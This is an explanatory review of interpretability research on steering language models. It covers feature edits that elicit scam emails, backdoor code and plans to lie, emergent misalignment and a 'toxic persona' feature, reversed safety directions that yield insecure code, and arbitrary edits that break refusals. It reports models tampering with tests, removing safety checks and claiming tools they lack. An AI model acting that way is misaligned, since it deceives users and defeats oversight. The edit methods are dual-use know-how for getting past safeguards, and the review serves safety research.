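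TRACE has the best results compared with a prompt. It led to a lower compliance rate than a safety reminder in four of the six settings, tied in one, and did slightly worse in the other. The largest difference was for Llama on S-Eval, where the rate was 11% with TRACE and 45% with the reminder. On Qwen, the reminder also raised refusals on safe prompts by 8 to 10 points, while TRACE barely changed them. Editing added only about 3% to generation time, but TRACE first needed 3 to 16 hours of codebook training for each combination of model and dataset.

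How much loss is acceptable depends on how often the edit is needed. If one request in a thousand is a jailbreak, a constant edit makes the model worse at the other 999. The Phi-3 study therefore proposes editing only when a separate classifier is unsure whether a prompt is safe. But a developer with a good classifier could block the prompts it flags instead. Editing would be most useful for borderline requests, where a block loses a legitimate answer and an edit might steer the model towards the safe part of it. To show this, researchers would need to compare edits, prompts and filters on the same borderline requests, and count both the useful answers each one loses and the harmful ones it prevents.

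## Can boosting a feature make a model produce harmful content?

Boosting certain features makes language models write malicious text they would otherwise avoid. In the best measurement, boosting one feature in OpenAI's GPT-4o raised the share of malicious answers from 0% to 57% on a set of mostly ordinary questions. The same edit hardly changed how often the model complied with harmful requests. None of the experiments below tested whether the resulting text would help anyone do harm.

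### Examples from Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues edited features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and several of the edits produced behaviour that the model's training should prevent. The model normally refuses to write a scam email, but it wrote one when they boosted a feature for such emails. Boosting a feature for hatred made it write abuse mixed with criticism of itself for that abuse, and boosting a feature for secrecy made it write a plan to lie to the user.

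The model's self-reproach suggests that the edit added hostility without undoing the model's training against it, and the output would be of little use to a propagandist. The scam email is closer to real misuse, because the edit overcame the model's refusal and the model wrote the email as asked.

Like the bridge and flattery edits, these are single examples without success rates. An edit that works one time in twenty has a 64% chance of working at least once in twenty attempts, so an edit with almost any success rate could produce one striking answer.

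Templeton and colleagues also found features for dangerous topics, including bioweapons. They report that such a feature exists, which is much weaker evidence than showing that boosting it produces harmful content. A model needs some representation of bioweapons to summarise a news story about an arms treaty, or to recognise a request it should refuse. The feature's existence therefore doesn't show that the model knows how to make a weapon, or that boosting the feature would produce usable instructions.

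### Emergent misalignment

OpenAI's work on GPT-4o reports rates, which the Claude examples lack. It began with a finding by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases like this, where training on one narrow kind of bad example also causes bad behaviour that the examples never covered.

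Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect outside code. They had GPT-4o write wrong answers in eight areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set. The copies gave malicious answers roughly 60% of the time, compared with about 20% for models trained on insecure code. Copies trained on correct answers gave none. In one example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model trained on bad car advice listed crimes when asked for quick ways to make money.

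Safety training did not prevent this. A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became misaligned to a similar degree after the same fine-tuning. The effect generally grew with size among versions of the model large enough to write coherently.

Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers instead of giving it bad answers to imitate. A score carries very little information, so they suspect that the training strengthens something the model already represents. The retrained models' reasoning supports this, since some of them occasionally wrote before answering that they were playing a "bad boy" character. If the model already has a feature for such a character, boosting that feature should cause the same behaviour without any training on bad examples.

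### From 2.1 million features to ten

To look for such a feature, Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's base model, the version that has not yet been trained to be an assistant. They ran this SAE on GPT-4o before and after the harmful fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 features whose average activity rose the most.

To see which of these features affect behaviour, the researchers boosted each one in the original GPT-4o, which had not been trained on the bad examples, and measured how malicious its answers became. They then adjusted the strength of the boost separately for each of the 40 most effective features and identified the ten that controlled the behaviour most strongly.

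The test consisted of 44 prompts from Betley and colleagues. Ten are about health, seven could invite unethical advice (such as a request for ways to make money fast), seven ask for opinions, six concern dangerous activities, and five ask what the model would do with power. The remaining nine cover vulnerable users, views about humanity and idle conversation. Most are questions an ordinary user might ask, so the test mainly measures whether the model produces malicious content without being asked for it, not whether it complies with harmful requests.

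Another copy of GPT-4o rated how evil each answer was on a scale from 1 to 5. The misalignment score is the share of answers rated 4 or 5. An answer counted as evil if it expressed an intent to harm or control people, or encouraged something illegal. Strange or extreme answers didn't count unless they were also harmful.

For every feature, Wang and colleagues used the strongest boost that left no more than 10% of the answers incoherent. Without this limit, they might have concluded that a feature caused harmful answers when it mostly produced gibberish. Even with the limit, OpenAI notes that answers sometimes became incoherent or broke off at strengths sufficient to cause misalignment. It calls this kind of edit a "blunt instrument" compared with fine-tuning, which can change behaviour more subtly.

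### The toxic persona feature

The most effective feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. In conversations with the chat model, it is most active on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without rules. Its highest activity in a prompt distinguished these jailbreaks from harmless prompts with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and from other kinds of jailbreak with a score of 0.93.

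When they boosted it in the original GPT-4o, 57% of the graded answers were malicious, in the style of a comically evil character. The next four features scored 43%, 38%, 23% and 15%, and the last five scored below 10%. The steep drop suggests that a strong edit alone doesn't make GPT-4o malicious. Six of the other nine features concern sarcasm or something similar, such as satire, scathing reviews and descriptions of what not to do.

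Wang and colleagues also used a broader set of 179 prompts to measure particular kinds of bad behaviour. The table compares two of the boosted features with two fine-tuned models.

| Measure | GPT-4o, no edit | Toxic persona boosted | Satire feature boosted | Fine-tuned on subtly wrong health advice | Fine-tuned on insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall misalignment | 0% | 57% | 38% | 60% | 20% |
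| Seeking power | 0% | 68% | 78% | 71% | 33% |
| Recommending illegal acts | 0% | 54% | 43% | 84% | 14% |
| Harming vulnerable users | 1% | 34% | 59% | 92% | 22% |
| Factual errors | 0% | 0% | 22% | 83% | 12% |
| Satirical or absurd answers | 1% | 1% | 39% | 0% | 2% |
| Failing to refuse harmful requests | 10% | 11% | 38% | 30% | 30% |

The last row matters most for misuse. Boosting the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts in more than half of the relevant answers, so a user who asked an innocent question might get criminal advice. The model still usually refused harmful requests, about as often as before. One explanation is that the feature changes the character the model plays without affecting how it handles an explicit harmful request.

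Other persona features did affect refusals. With the satire feature boosted, the model failed to refuse 38% of the time, and a feature for sarcasm in fiction raised the rate to 22%. The other eight features left it between 10% and 14%. Boosting satire weakened refusals more than boosting toxicity did, which is another case of a label predicting an edit's effects poorly.

The row for factual errors is less reassuring, because the toxic persona edit didn't increase them at all on this test, even though edits often damage a model's abilities. The models fine-tuned on wrong advice, by contrast, made factual errors most of the time. An edit can therefore make a model malicious without making it less accurate, at least on these questions. The test has fewer than twenty prompts per category on average, so small differences between the columns mean little.

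The 57% score also excludes refusals and answers that were garbled, off-topic or plainly satirical, which Wang and colleagues replaced with new ones. If the boosted model had refused half of the questions, for example, a score of 57% would mean malicious answers in fewer than a third of all attempts. Wang and colleagues chose the features and strengths using the same 44 prompts, which probably makes the scores somewhat too high. That could explain much of the 6% scored by the weakest features, but hardly a rise from 0% to 57%.

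### Suppressing the same feature

Suppressing the toxic persona feature made the fine-tuned models less malicious. This almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but not in the one trained on bad legal advice, where other features presumably contributed more. Further training on about 120 examples of secure code also reduced one insecure-code model's misalignment score from 17.7% to 0.1%.

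Wang and colleagues tested why training on bad advice would strengthen this feature. They boosted it in the original GPT-4o and measured how well the model predicted the training answers. Its predictions improved on every set of wrong advice and got worse on almost every set of correct advice. So a model being trained on wrong answers can get better at predicting them by making the feature more active. The feature also represents a character who behaves badly in many other ways, which would explain why the behaviour spreads to unrelated topics.

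The feature could also serve as a warning sign. In GPT-4o, the increase in its activity perfectly separated the models that became misaligned after training on bad code or advice from those trained on correct examples. The feature was already more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the models still gave no malicious answers to the 44 prompts.

That test didn't cover some kinds of bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-4o to cheat on programming tasks by tampering with the tests. It scored 0% for misalignment, but the toxic persona feature had become more active, and the model was more deceptive in other tests. By comparing it with the original, the researchers found one feature for deception and another for descriptions of crimes. When they boosted either feature in the original GPT-4o, it more often claimed to have answers that required tools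 it lacked, removed safety checks that blocked its task, and invented facts about events after its training. The edits therefore affected how the model handled tasks, not just whether it talked like a villain.

OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), examines the features that became less active after training on bad advice. Many of them concern answering questions or giving practical advice. The feature whose activity fell most is strongly active at the start of every assistant reply and seems to represent the assistant's usual character. Boosting it in the misaligned models lowered their misalignment scores to below 1%, and fewer than 1% of the answers were incoherent.

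The reverse edit, suppressing the best of these assistant features in the original GPT-4o, had a much weaker effect, with only a limited ability to make the model malicious. By contrast, boosting the toxic persona features causes malice, and suppressing them reduces it. OpenAI concludes that the persona features drive the misbehaviour, while the assistant features protect against it. Someone trying to misuse the model would apparently have to add a harmful character as well as remove the helpful one.

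### The replication on open-weight models

*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) partly replicates these results in two much smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers fine-tuned both on bad medical advice and found the 200 SAE features, out of about 131,000, that best matched the resulting change in activations. They then used labels written by another model and a rough test of each feature's effect to pick ten per model that seemed relevant to the misbehaviour.

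Boosting one feature in Llama produced a character eager to cause destruction, and boosting another produced a character who wanted to control people through manipulation. Boosting a cruelty feature made Qwen describe enjoying other people's pain. But boosting a nonsense feature in Llama made it answer a question about earning money with instructions too absurd to harm anyone.

These boosted answers are selected examples, like those from Claude 3 Sonnet. The replication provides better evidence on suppression. The researchers set all ten features to zero in each misaligned model and collected 64 answers to each of eight questions. The share of misaligned answers fell significantly while the text stayed coherent, but some misaligned answers remained, so the ten features explain only part of the behaviour. One reason may be that setting a feature to zero can leave related features intact.

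The chosen features were fairly stable. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds, all ten Llama features were among the 200 most affected in every run. Five of the ten Qwen features were among the top 200 in every run, and nine were in at least two runs.

Many of these features also became stronger, though usually by less, when the researchers fine-tuned on *good* medical advice, which fits less well with OpenAI's account. This surprised the researchers, who suggest with very low confidence that chat training suppresses such features and any later fine-tuning partly undoes the suppression. So in these smaller models, a stronger villain feature is a weaker sign of bad training data than the toxic persona feature was in GPT-4o.

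OpenAI trained its SAE only on general text, while the open-weight project included conversations and a small share of misaligned examples. In an early comparison on Llama, SAEs trained on general text alone yielded fewer relevant features. OpenAI may have succeeded without conversations because its SAE had 16 times as many features and was trained on about 200 times as much text, but nobody has tested this directly.

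### Does any of this make the models dangerous?

Editing a model's bioweapons feature can make the model help build a bioweapon only if three separate claims are true. The model must represent the concept, the edit must bring out the harmful behaviour, and the resulting text must give real help to someone who means harm.

A model trained on large amounts of internet text will almost certainly have features that represent scams, hatred and weapons. Templeton and colleagues argue that the mere existence of such features should not change anyone's estimate of how dangerous a model is, because knowing about lies is different from being capable of lying, and both are different from actually lying in the real world. That seems right, because a model without these features would be worse at spotting scams and not obviously safer.

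Templeton and colleagues reply that finding and controlling these features matters even if their existence doesn't. A developer learns much more from discovering that boosting a single feature can make an assistant act like a villain than from discovering that the model represents villains. The replication strengthens this point, because a small project found similar features in open-weight models with far less data than OpenAI used. Feature editing isn't necessarily the most effective way to corrupt a model, though. The copy of GPT-4o trained on bad health advice scored higher than the toxic persona edit on nearly every kind of bad behaviour in the table.

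The experiments on GPT-4o show that an edit can bring out malicious behaviour, but they mostly measure the model's attitude. An answer that expresses a wish to rule the world by force counts as misaligned even if it contains no information that anyone could use. The score also does not depend on competence, so a vague suggestion to commit fraud could score the same as a workable plan for it.

A model helps with a harmful request only if it complies and gives a usable answer, and an edit can make one more likely and the other less likely. Suppose an unedited model complies with 10% of harmful requests, and 80% of those answers are accurate enough to use. It gives usable help 8% of the time. If an edit raises compliance to 40% but damages the model so that only 20% of its answers are usable, the result is still 8%. The toxic persona edit barely changed compliance and didn't increase factual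 errors, but ordinary factual questions are a poor test of whether the model could explain a difficult and dangerous procedure. Judging how much the model helps would also require comparing its answers with what the person could get from a search engine or another model.

The risk depends on the kind of harm. A model that writes a scam email has done much of the scammer's work, although people can also write such emails themselves. A bioweapon would require materials, equipment and practical skill, and a model willing to discuss bioweapons might not be able to help with any of these. Editing a feature can only bring out abilities the model already has, so the same change in willingness would matter more in a model with greater scientific knowledge than GPT-4o. Weak or theatrical answers from GPT-4o would be little reassurance about such a model.

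Boosting a feature can also cause harm that requires no expertise from the model. Most of the 44 prompts come from imagined users with ordinary questions, some of them in distress. Boosting the toxic persona feature raised the rate of harm to vulnerable users from 1% to 34%, and boosting the satire feature raised it to 59%. An edited model would endanger people who used it without knowing about the edit, even if it gave criminals no useful help.

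## Can the same edits make a model write unsafe code?

Edits can make small open-weight models write insecure code more often, but the size of the effect varies widely. Most researchers in this area were looking for directions that make a model's code safer, and several then tested the reverse edit. In the strongest result, the reverse edit lowered the share of programs that used cryptography securely by 11 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model. In other experiments it changed little, and occasionally it made the code safer. These experiments all used contrastive directions. For SAE features, the evidence is a few examples from Claude 3 Sonnet.

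### Why code is a separate case

People who get malicious advice can often tell that something is wrong with it, but an insecure program may do exactly what they asked for. A login page can work for every honest visitor and still let an attacker read the database. Someone who asked a model for the page because they can't write one themselves is unlikely to notice. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people with coding assistants wrote less secure code and were overconfident about it.

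Unedited models often write insecure code too. Wendlinger and colleagues cite an estimate that roughly 40% of the code written by GitHub Copilot, a widely used assistant, contains vulnerabilities. If an edit raised that rate, each new flaw would look like an ordinary mistake.

Flaws in code are easier to count than flattery or malice. A static analyser checks a program against rules for known flaws without running it. Many vulnerabilities consist of one function call or one missing check, so people are less likely to disagree about them than about how evil an answer is.

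Researchers also have to test whether the program works, because a program that does nothing has no vulnerabilities. Wendlinger and colleagues put a comment about security before the code that StarCoder2, an open-weight coding model, had to complete. The share of secure programs rose from 61% to 82%, but the share that passed their functional tests fell from 73% to 20%, because the model had often written only more comments.

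### Three features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues found three features in Claude 3 Sonnet related to unsafe code. The first is the code error feature described earlier. The second is active on security vulnerabilities and on images of people bypassing security measures. The third is active on discussions of backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system. It also responds to images of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive inside, so it seems to represent concealed devices in general.

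With the vulnerability feature boosted, the model wrote a program with a buffer overflow, a bug that lets a program write data past the memory reserved for it. Attackers can sometimes exploit this bug to run their own code. The program also failed to release memory it had finished with. The unedited model made neither mistake. With the backdoor feature boosted, the model wrote code that opened a network port and sent the user's input to it. It also added comments identifying the code as a backdoor, which would have alerted almost anyone who read them.

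When Templeton and colleagues boosted the code error feature and showed the model correct code, the model predicted an error message. When they suppressed the feature, the model predicted a faulty program's output as if the bug weren't there. With the feature still suppressed and a prompt that invited another line of code, the model rewrote the program without the bug, although the researchers caution that this depended on details of the prompt.

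Although the bug seemed to disappear, the program in the prompt was still faulty, so a model edited this way might tell a programmer that broken code works. Suppressing a feature for errors could therefore make a model worse at reviewing code even if it made the model better at writing it.

These are single examples, like Templeton and colleagues' other edits. Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) used hundreds of programs in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, but they only tested whether SAE features can detect bugs. They ran pairs of Java functions, one with a bug and one with the bug fixed, through GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B. They then trained a classifier on the features whose activity differed most within the pairs.

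The best F1 scores on three collections of bugs were 0.89, 0.76 and 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are correct and the share of bugs that the classifier finds. Half of the functions had bugs, so a classifier that called every function buggy would also score 0.67, which makes the lowest score weak evidence of detection. The highest score came from the smallest collection, with fewer than 40 functions in the test.

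Melo and colleagues show that SAE features carry some information about bugs. This doesn't show that boosting those features would make a model write bugs, because a feature's activity poorly predicts the effect of editing it.

### Steering towards secure code

The larger experiments use contrastive directions, which researchers compute from secure and insecure versions of similar programs. In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025) first asked three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder whether a piece of code had a particular vulnerability. The answers were right 40 to 51% of the time, no better than chance. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, was right 69 to 82% of the time.

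The steering method Mixture of Corrections trains one probe and one correction for each type of vulnerability. While the model writes, each probe checks whether the current activation resembles those from flawed code. If it does, the method adds the matching correction, which fades as the answer gets longer. Because corrections accumulate, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 70% of a set of programming problems without fading, compared with 82% with fading and 80% with no edit at all.

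In that model, the best version of the method raised the share of secure programs from 76.8% to 85.7%. The gains were much smaller in the 3-billion model (83.8% to 85.0%) and the 14-billion model (87.8% to 88.5%). The paper's summary reports an 8.9-point gain in security together with a 2.1-point gain in problems solved, but the two gains come from different versions of the method.

Wendlinger and colleagues added one general direction for secure code at every token. They found that directions computed from Python, C++ and Java are similar, with cosines between 0.58 and 0.95 depending on the model and the pair of languages, so a direction from Python alone was enough for their tests in other languages. In six models with 7 to 16 billion parameters, the edit raised the share of programs that were both secure and working by 1 to 7.5 percentage points.

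They also report that the activations often reflect a flaw while the model is writing it. For example, when the model wrote code that hashed a password with an outdated method, the activations at key tokens pointed strongly away from the secure direction. This agrees with the gap between probes and answers in Yu and colleagues' experiment. A model can evidently represent that code is insecure and still write it, which is one reason to expect that an edit could change the outcome.

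Cryptography allows a more controlled test, because many mistakes there come from one wrong choice, such as an outdated hash function or a key that anyone could guess. In *Many Repairs, One Direction*, Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026) built 48,000 pairs of programs that differ in one such choice. The pairs cover ten kinds of mistake in four programming languages.

Each kind of mistake had its own direction. Directions for the same mistake in different languages had average cosines of 0.61 to 0.69, while those for different mistakes in the same language averaged about 0.1. But the directions also shared a small component. The researchers' method, CrypSteer, extracts this component and uses it as a single direction for all ten mistakes. It raised the share of secure programs by 5 to 15 percentage points in five models. The shared component also affects mistakes that were not used to find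 it, since at least 70% of the gain remained in every model when the researchers left out the target mistake while computing the direction.

### DuoSteer

*Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (Yan and Yao, 2026) is the most detailed study of steering towards secure code. Its method, DuoSteer, edits individual attention heads. Each attention layer has several heads that move information between tokens separately, and Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads in total.

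Yan and Yao collected 9,342 pairs of safe and vulnerable Python programs written by Llama 3.1 8B itself. The pairs cover five types of vulnerability, and CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, classified each program as safe or vulnerable. In 4,260 of the pairs, Llama wrote both programs in response to the same ordinary prompt. Yan and Yao computed the safety direction only from these pairs, so that it would not capture differences between prompts.

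Pushing the model along the safety direction alone often reduced vulnerabilities but also made the code less likely to work. On code injection tasks, for example, it lowered the vulnerability rate from 51% to 33%, but also cut the share of correct programs from 25% to 10%. DuoSteer therefore adds a second direction, for correctness. The researchers computed it by comparing correct and incorrect programs that were all safe, so that it wouldn't reflect differences in security. DuoSteer applies each direction to its own set of heads, and applies the sum of the two to the few heads in both sets.

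The table shows the results on new tasks, 70 for path traversal and 51 for each of the other types. GPT-4.1 judged whether each program was correct.

| Type of flaw | What can go wrong | Vulnerable, no edit | Vulnerable, DuoSteer | Correct, no edit | Correct, DuoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | A user reaches files outside the intended folder | 32.9% | 30.0% | 72.9% | 61.4% |
| Cross-site scripting | A web page runs a script that a visitor supplied | 54.9% | 3.9% | 90.2% | 82.3% |
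| Code injection | The program runs a user's input as code | 51.0% | 37.2% | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| Improper certificate validation | The program connects to an impostor's server | 5.9% | 7.8% | 41.2% | 60.8% |
| Unsafe deserialisation | Loading stored data runs code hidden in it | 64.7% | 0.0% | 58.8% | 94.1% |

Yan and Yao report that the vulnerability rate fell by an average of 26.9 percentage points, although the five rows of the table average 26.1. Two vulnerability types account for nearly all of the reduction. The rate rose for certificate validation, but only by one program (4 out of 51 instead of 3). Correctness rose by an average of 7.5 points.

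The differences between types of flaw may depend on how programmers fix them. About 71% of the deserialisation pairs replace a dangerous function with a safe one, so the pairs point in much the same direction. For path traversal, 64% of the pairs have no single recognisable kind of fix. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results, and it rests on five types. Code injection fits it badly, since most of those pairs also replace a function.

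The fall from 64.7% to 0% comes from a test in which the model always generated its most probable next token. In practice, models usually sample at random from the likely tokens. Yan and Yao repeated the test with random sampling and reported a combined score, the share of correct programs multiplied by the share of programs without the flaw. For deserialisation, DuoSteer raised this score from 9.7 to 39.6, but this was still far below the 94.1 it reached in the main test.

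They also chose the settings using the same tasks on which they report results. This inflated the results only slightly. With settings chosen on separate data, the combined score still improved for four of the five types, and the average was 55.0 instead of 57.9, compared with 32.3 without an edit.

Prompting did better than SAE edits on most of the tests in earlier sections, but DuoSteer compares well with it here. A prompt listing pitfalls to avoid lowered the vulnerability rate by 25 points on average, nearly as much as DuoSteer, but it also lowered correctness by about 18 points. Fine-tuning on safe and correct programs lowered the vulnerability rate by only 5 points and correctness by 13. DuoSteer cut the vulnerability rate by about 13 points on average in a second model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, half as much as in Llama.

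### Where a flaw shows and where it comes from

To choose which heads to edit, Yan and Yao looked separately for the places where a flaw is visible in the activations and the places that cause it. They first trained a linear probe on each layer and each head to distinguish safe from vulnerable programs. The probes on whole layers worked well, with the best reaching 71 to 87% accuracy depending on the type of flaw. Results for single heads varied far more. Probes on 960 of the 1,024 heads reached at least 65% accuracy for certificate validation, but none did for path traversal.

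To find the causes, they switched off one head at a time. Let $\ell(r)$ be the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to a program $r$. The model's preference for safe code is

$$\delta = \ell(r_{\text{safe}}) - \ell(r_{\text{vulnerable}})$$

and the effect of a head is the change in $\delta$ when its output is set to zero. Suppose the averages are −0.40 for the safe program and −0.50 for the vulnerable one, so the preference is 0.10. If it drops to 0.04 with the head switched off, the effect is −0.06, which means that the head normally favours safe code.

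The researchers measured this effect in the 256 heads with the most accurate probes. Probe accuracy had almost no relation to the effect (rank correlations between −0.07 and 0.02). The most influential head for each type of flaw ranked between 64th and 249th for probe accuracy. A head can contain information about a flaw without causing it, because an earlier part of the model has already determined the flaw.

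The correlation would probably be somewhat higher over all 1,024 heads, because looking only at the top quarter of a ranking usually weakens a relationship. For path traversal, even the best probes were poor, so their order may be mostly noise. The result is still strong evidence against choosing heads by probe accuracy alone.

The steering results were more mixed. Adding the safety direction at the most influential heads lowered the vulnerability rate by an average of 21 points over the five types, compared with only 9 points at the heads with the best probes. But steering the influential heads also did more damage to working code, and both methods averaged 42.2 on the combined score. Yan and Yao chose each method's settings by this score, so comparing vulnerability rates alone exaggerates the advantage of the influential heads.

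### Reversing a safety direction

If adding a direction makes code safer, subtracting it should make code less safe. For very small edits this follows from calculus. Let $S(a)$ be the share of secure programs at steering strength $a$. Then

$$S(a) - S(0) \approx g\,a + h\,a^2$$

where $g$ and $h$ are constants. Changing the sign of $a$ reverses the first term but leaves the second alone. The second term covers effects that are the same in both directions, such as damage from moving the activation away from its normal range. The edits in these experiments are not very small, so calculus alone can't settle how far the argument holds.

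Yan and Yao note that reversing their direction could, in principle, produce more vulnerable code, and they recommend against it, but they did not measure the effect. The other three studies measured it, and the clearest results come from Lu and colleagues, who tested 6,000 programs for each model and setting. The last two columns below, calculated from Lu and colleagues' published rates, show the share of programs that were not secure but passed basic checks that the code was well formed and made the required calls to the cryptographic software.

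| Model | Secure, no edit | Secure, towards safety | Secure, reversed | Valid but insecure, no edit | Valid but insecure, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.1% | 77.1% | 33.2% | 25.2% | 35.6% |
| CodeGemma 7B | 46.3% | 56.7% | 28.6% | 16.6% | 23.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.2% | 67.0% | 36.2% | 29.9% | 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 64.2% | 69.5% | 50.4% | 23.2% | 33.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 61.9% | 68.7% | 50.8% | 33.3% | 42.3% |

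The reversed edit lowered security in every model by more than the original edit had raised it. In Llama, the original edit raised security by 15.0 points and the reversed edit lowered it by 28.9. Splitting these changes as in the formula gives 21.9 points for the part that changes sign and −6.9 for the part that doesn't, so most of the effect reverses. The rest could be general damage, or it could arise because a model that starts at 62% has more room to get worse than to get better.

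The reversed edit is less dangerous than it looks from the fall in security alone, because it also leaves fewer programs that work. In Llama, the share of valid programs dropped from 73% to 54%. Many of the programs that stopped being secure also stopped being valid, and a program that doesn't run can't expose anyone's data. The share of programs that were valid but insecure rose by 10 points, about a third of the 29-point fall in security. The other four models kept most of their validity, and their share of valid but insecure programs rose by 6 to 12 points.

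Wendlinger and colleagues found a smaller effect on a broader range of flaws. Reversing their direction lowered the share of secure programs by 6 to 8 points in four models and hardly at all in the two Llama models. Programs passed functional tests at almost the same rate as before. The share that passed those tests but still had a flaw rose in only three of the six models, by 6 to 7 points each. In one example, the reversed edit made Llama 3.1 8B build a database command by pasting in the user's input, which lets an attacker add their own commands. With the original edit, the model passed the input separately, which is the safe method.

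In a simpler test, Llama had to choose between a secure and an insecure program, and the reversed direction changed more of its answers than the original direction did. But when Llama had to write the code itself, reversing the direction had almost no effect on security. A model's choice between two finished programs is therefore a poor predictor of how secure its own code will be.

Yu and colleagues got the weakest results. They tested four versions of their method in three models, and the largest fall in security was 5.3 points. In two of the twelve cases the code became safer. However, their reversed edit subtracts all the corrections at once at every token, whereas the original adds a correction only when a probe detects a particular flaw. They suspect that some of the corrections cancel out.

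As discussed earlier, suppressing an SAE feature is less predictable than boosting one because suppression removes a topic without specifying a replacement. A contrastive direction for code has less of this problem because its insecure end is as specific as its secure end, particularly in cryptography, where each pair contains one secure choice and one insecure one. This may be why reversing the direction worked best for cryptography. The difference also means that the results don't carry over to SAE features. Suppressing the vulnerability feature in Claude 3 Sonnet might not produce secure code, and the single buffer overflow from boosting it doesn't show how often boosting would succeed.

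An edit that makes code only slightly safer may still have a strong effect when reversed. In Mistral, one of the models that Wendlinger and colleagues tested, the original edit raised the share of secure programs by only 2 percentage points, but the reversed edit lowered it by 7. DuoSteer's results are therefore weak evidence of what reversing its edit would do. For deserialisation, the vulnerability rate could rise by at most 35 points, since it starts at 65%. For path traversal, where the edit barely helped, reversing it might have no effect or do real damage.

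People who want insecure code for themselves have little need for such an edit. Yan and Yao got some of their vulnerable programs by asking Llama for them. An edit matters more when the person asking for the code doesn't know about it, because it works without any suspicious instruction in the prompt.

### What the detectors count

A static analyser only finds flaws that its rules describe. If it misses half of all flaws regardless of the edit, a true rise from 20% to 40% is measured as a rise from 10% to 20%, so the measurements understate both the harm from a reversed edit and the benefit of the original. An edit could also make a model swap flaws that the analyser recognises for ones it doesn't, so the code would look safer without being safer. Yan and Yao therefore describe their measure as the rate of detectable vulnerabilities.

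Wendlinger and colleagues reduced this risk in their main test by using two analysers and counting a program as insecure if either flagged it. The original edit also raised the share of secure, working code by 1 to 3 points on a benchmark that checks for flaws by running the programs. They did not report results for the reversed edit on that benchmark.

Lu and colleagues use a narrower test, in which a program counts as secure if it gets one specified choice right, such as the hash function, even if it has other flaws. This makes the labels clearer, but a 29-point fall on such a test is not comparable with a 7-point fall on a test that covers dozens of flaws.

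The measures of working code also have limits. For code injection, GPT-4.1 judged 25% of the programs Llama wrote without edits to the model to be correct, but 43% passed the tasks' own tests. DuoSteer changed both measures in the same direction, but they give different estimates of how much of the code works. Path traversal and certificate validation had no such tests, so the 20-point gain in correctness for certificate validation depends entirely on GPT-4.1's judgement.

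The models in the steering experiments have 3 to 16 billion parameters, and the tasks are short, self-contained programs. Commercial coding assistants use much larger models and work inside existing projects, where a flaw can come from how several files interact. A larger model might represent security more clearly, which could make both the original and the reversed edit more effective. It might also be better at correcting a flaw later in the same program.

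## Do harmless edits weaken a model's safeguards?

An edit made for a harmless purpose can make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. In the largest test with SAE features, edits to single features made Llama 3.1 8B give harmful answers to about 5% of harmful requests, all of which it had refused before. Edits along random directions had about the same effect, so most of the effect seems to come from disturbing the model's activations, whatever the feature represents. Some contrastive directions meant to make models more useful had much larger effects, especially when combined with existing jailbreaks.

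### A thousand features and a hundred requests

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, boosted 1,000 SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B, one at a time. They gave the model 100 harmful requests with each edit, in ten categories such as fraud, malware and privacy violations. They also tested 1,000 random directions in Llama and in two other models. A random direction doesn't represent any concept, so it shows the effect of an edit of a given size by itself. Before the edits, none of the models complied with any of the requests.

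The researchers had another language model judge whether each answer was harmful and told it to count incoherent or repetitive text as safe. They chose an edit strength for Llama that lowered its general knowledge score by less than 1%.

| Edit | Harmful answers | Edits that broke at least five refusals |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% | 353 of 1,000 |
| Random directions, Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% | 387 of 1,000 |
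| Random directions, Qwen2.5-7B | 3.8% | 313 of 1,000 |

The paper's text gives the number of features that broke at least five refusals as 353, but a figure caption gives it as 668. The lower number seems more plausible because it is closer to the results for random directions.

Of the 1,000 features, 817 broke at least one of the 100 refusals, 183 broke none, and the worst broke 35. Each feature had 100 chances, so even a low failure rate per request would make the first count high. If every feature had the same 4.6% chance on each request, about 990 would have broken at least one refusal ($1 - 0.954^{100} \approx 0.99$), and a feature that broke 35 would be practically impossible. The failures are therefore concentrated in some features.

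A feature's label does not show whether editing it will weaken the model's safeguards. The most harmful features had labels for innocuous concepts. A feature that stopped the model from refusing requests in one category often failed to do so in others. In one example, an edit made the model answer in another language, as the label suggested, but the model also complied with a harmful request.

### What the random baseline shows

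Over the 100 requests, SAE features and random directions both produced harmful answers 4.6% of the time, which suggests that the features' concepts weren't what weakened the refusals. The simplest explanation is that a large enough push in almost any direction can disrupt whatever computation leads the model to refuse. A developer therefore probably wouldn't reduce the harm much by choosing features with safer labels.

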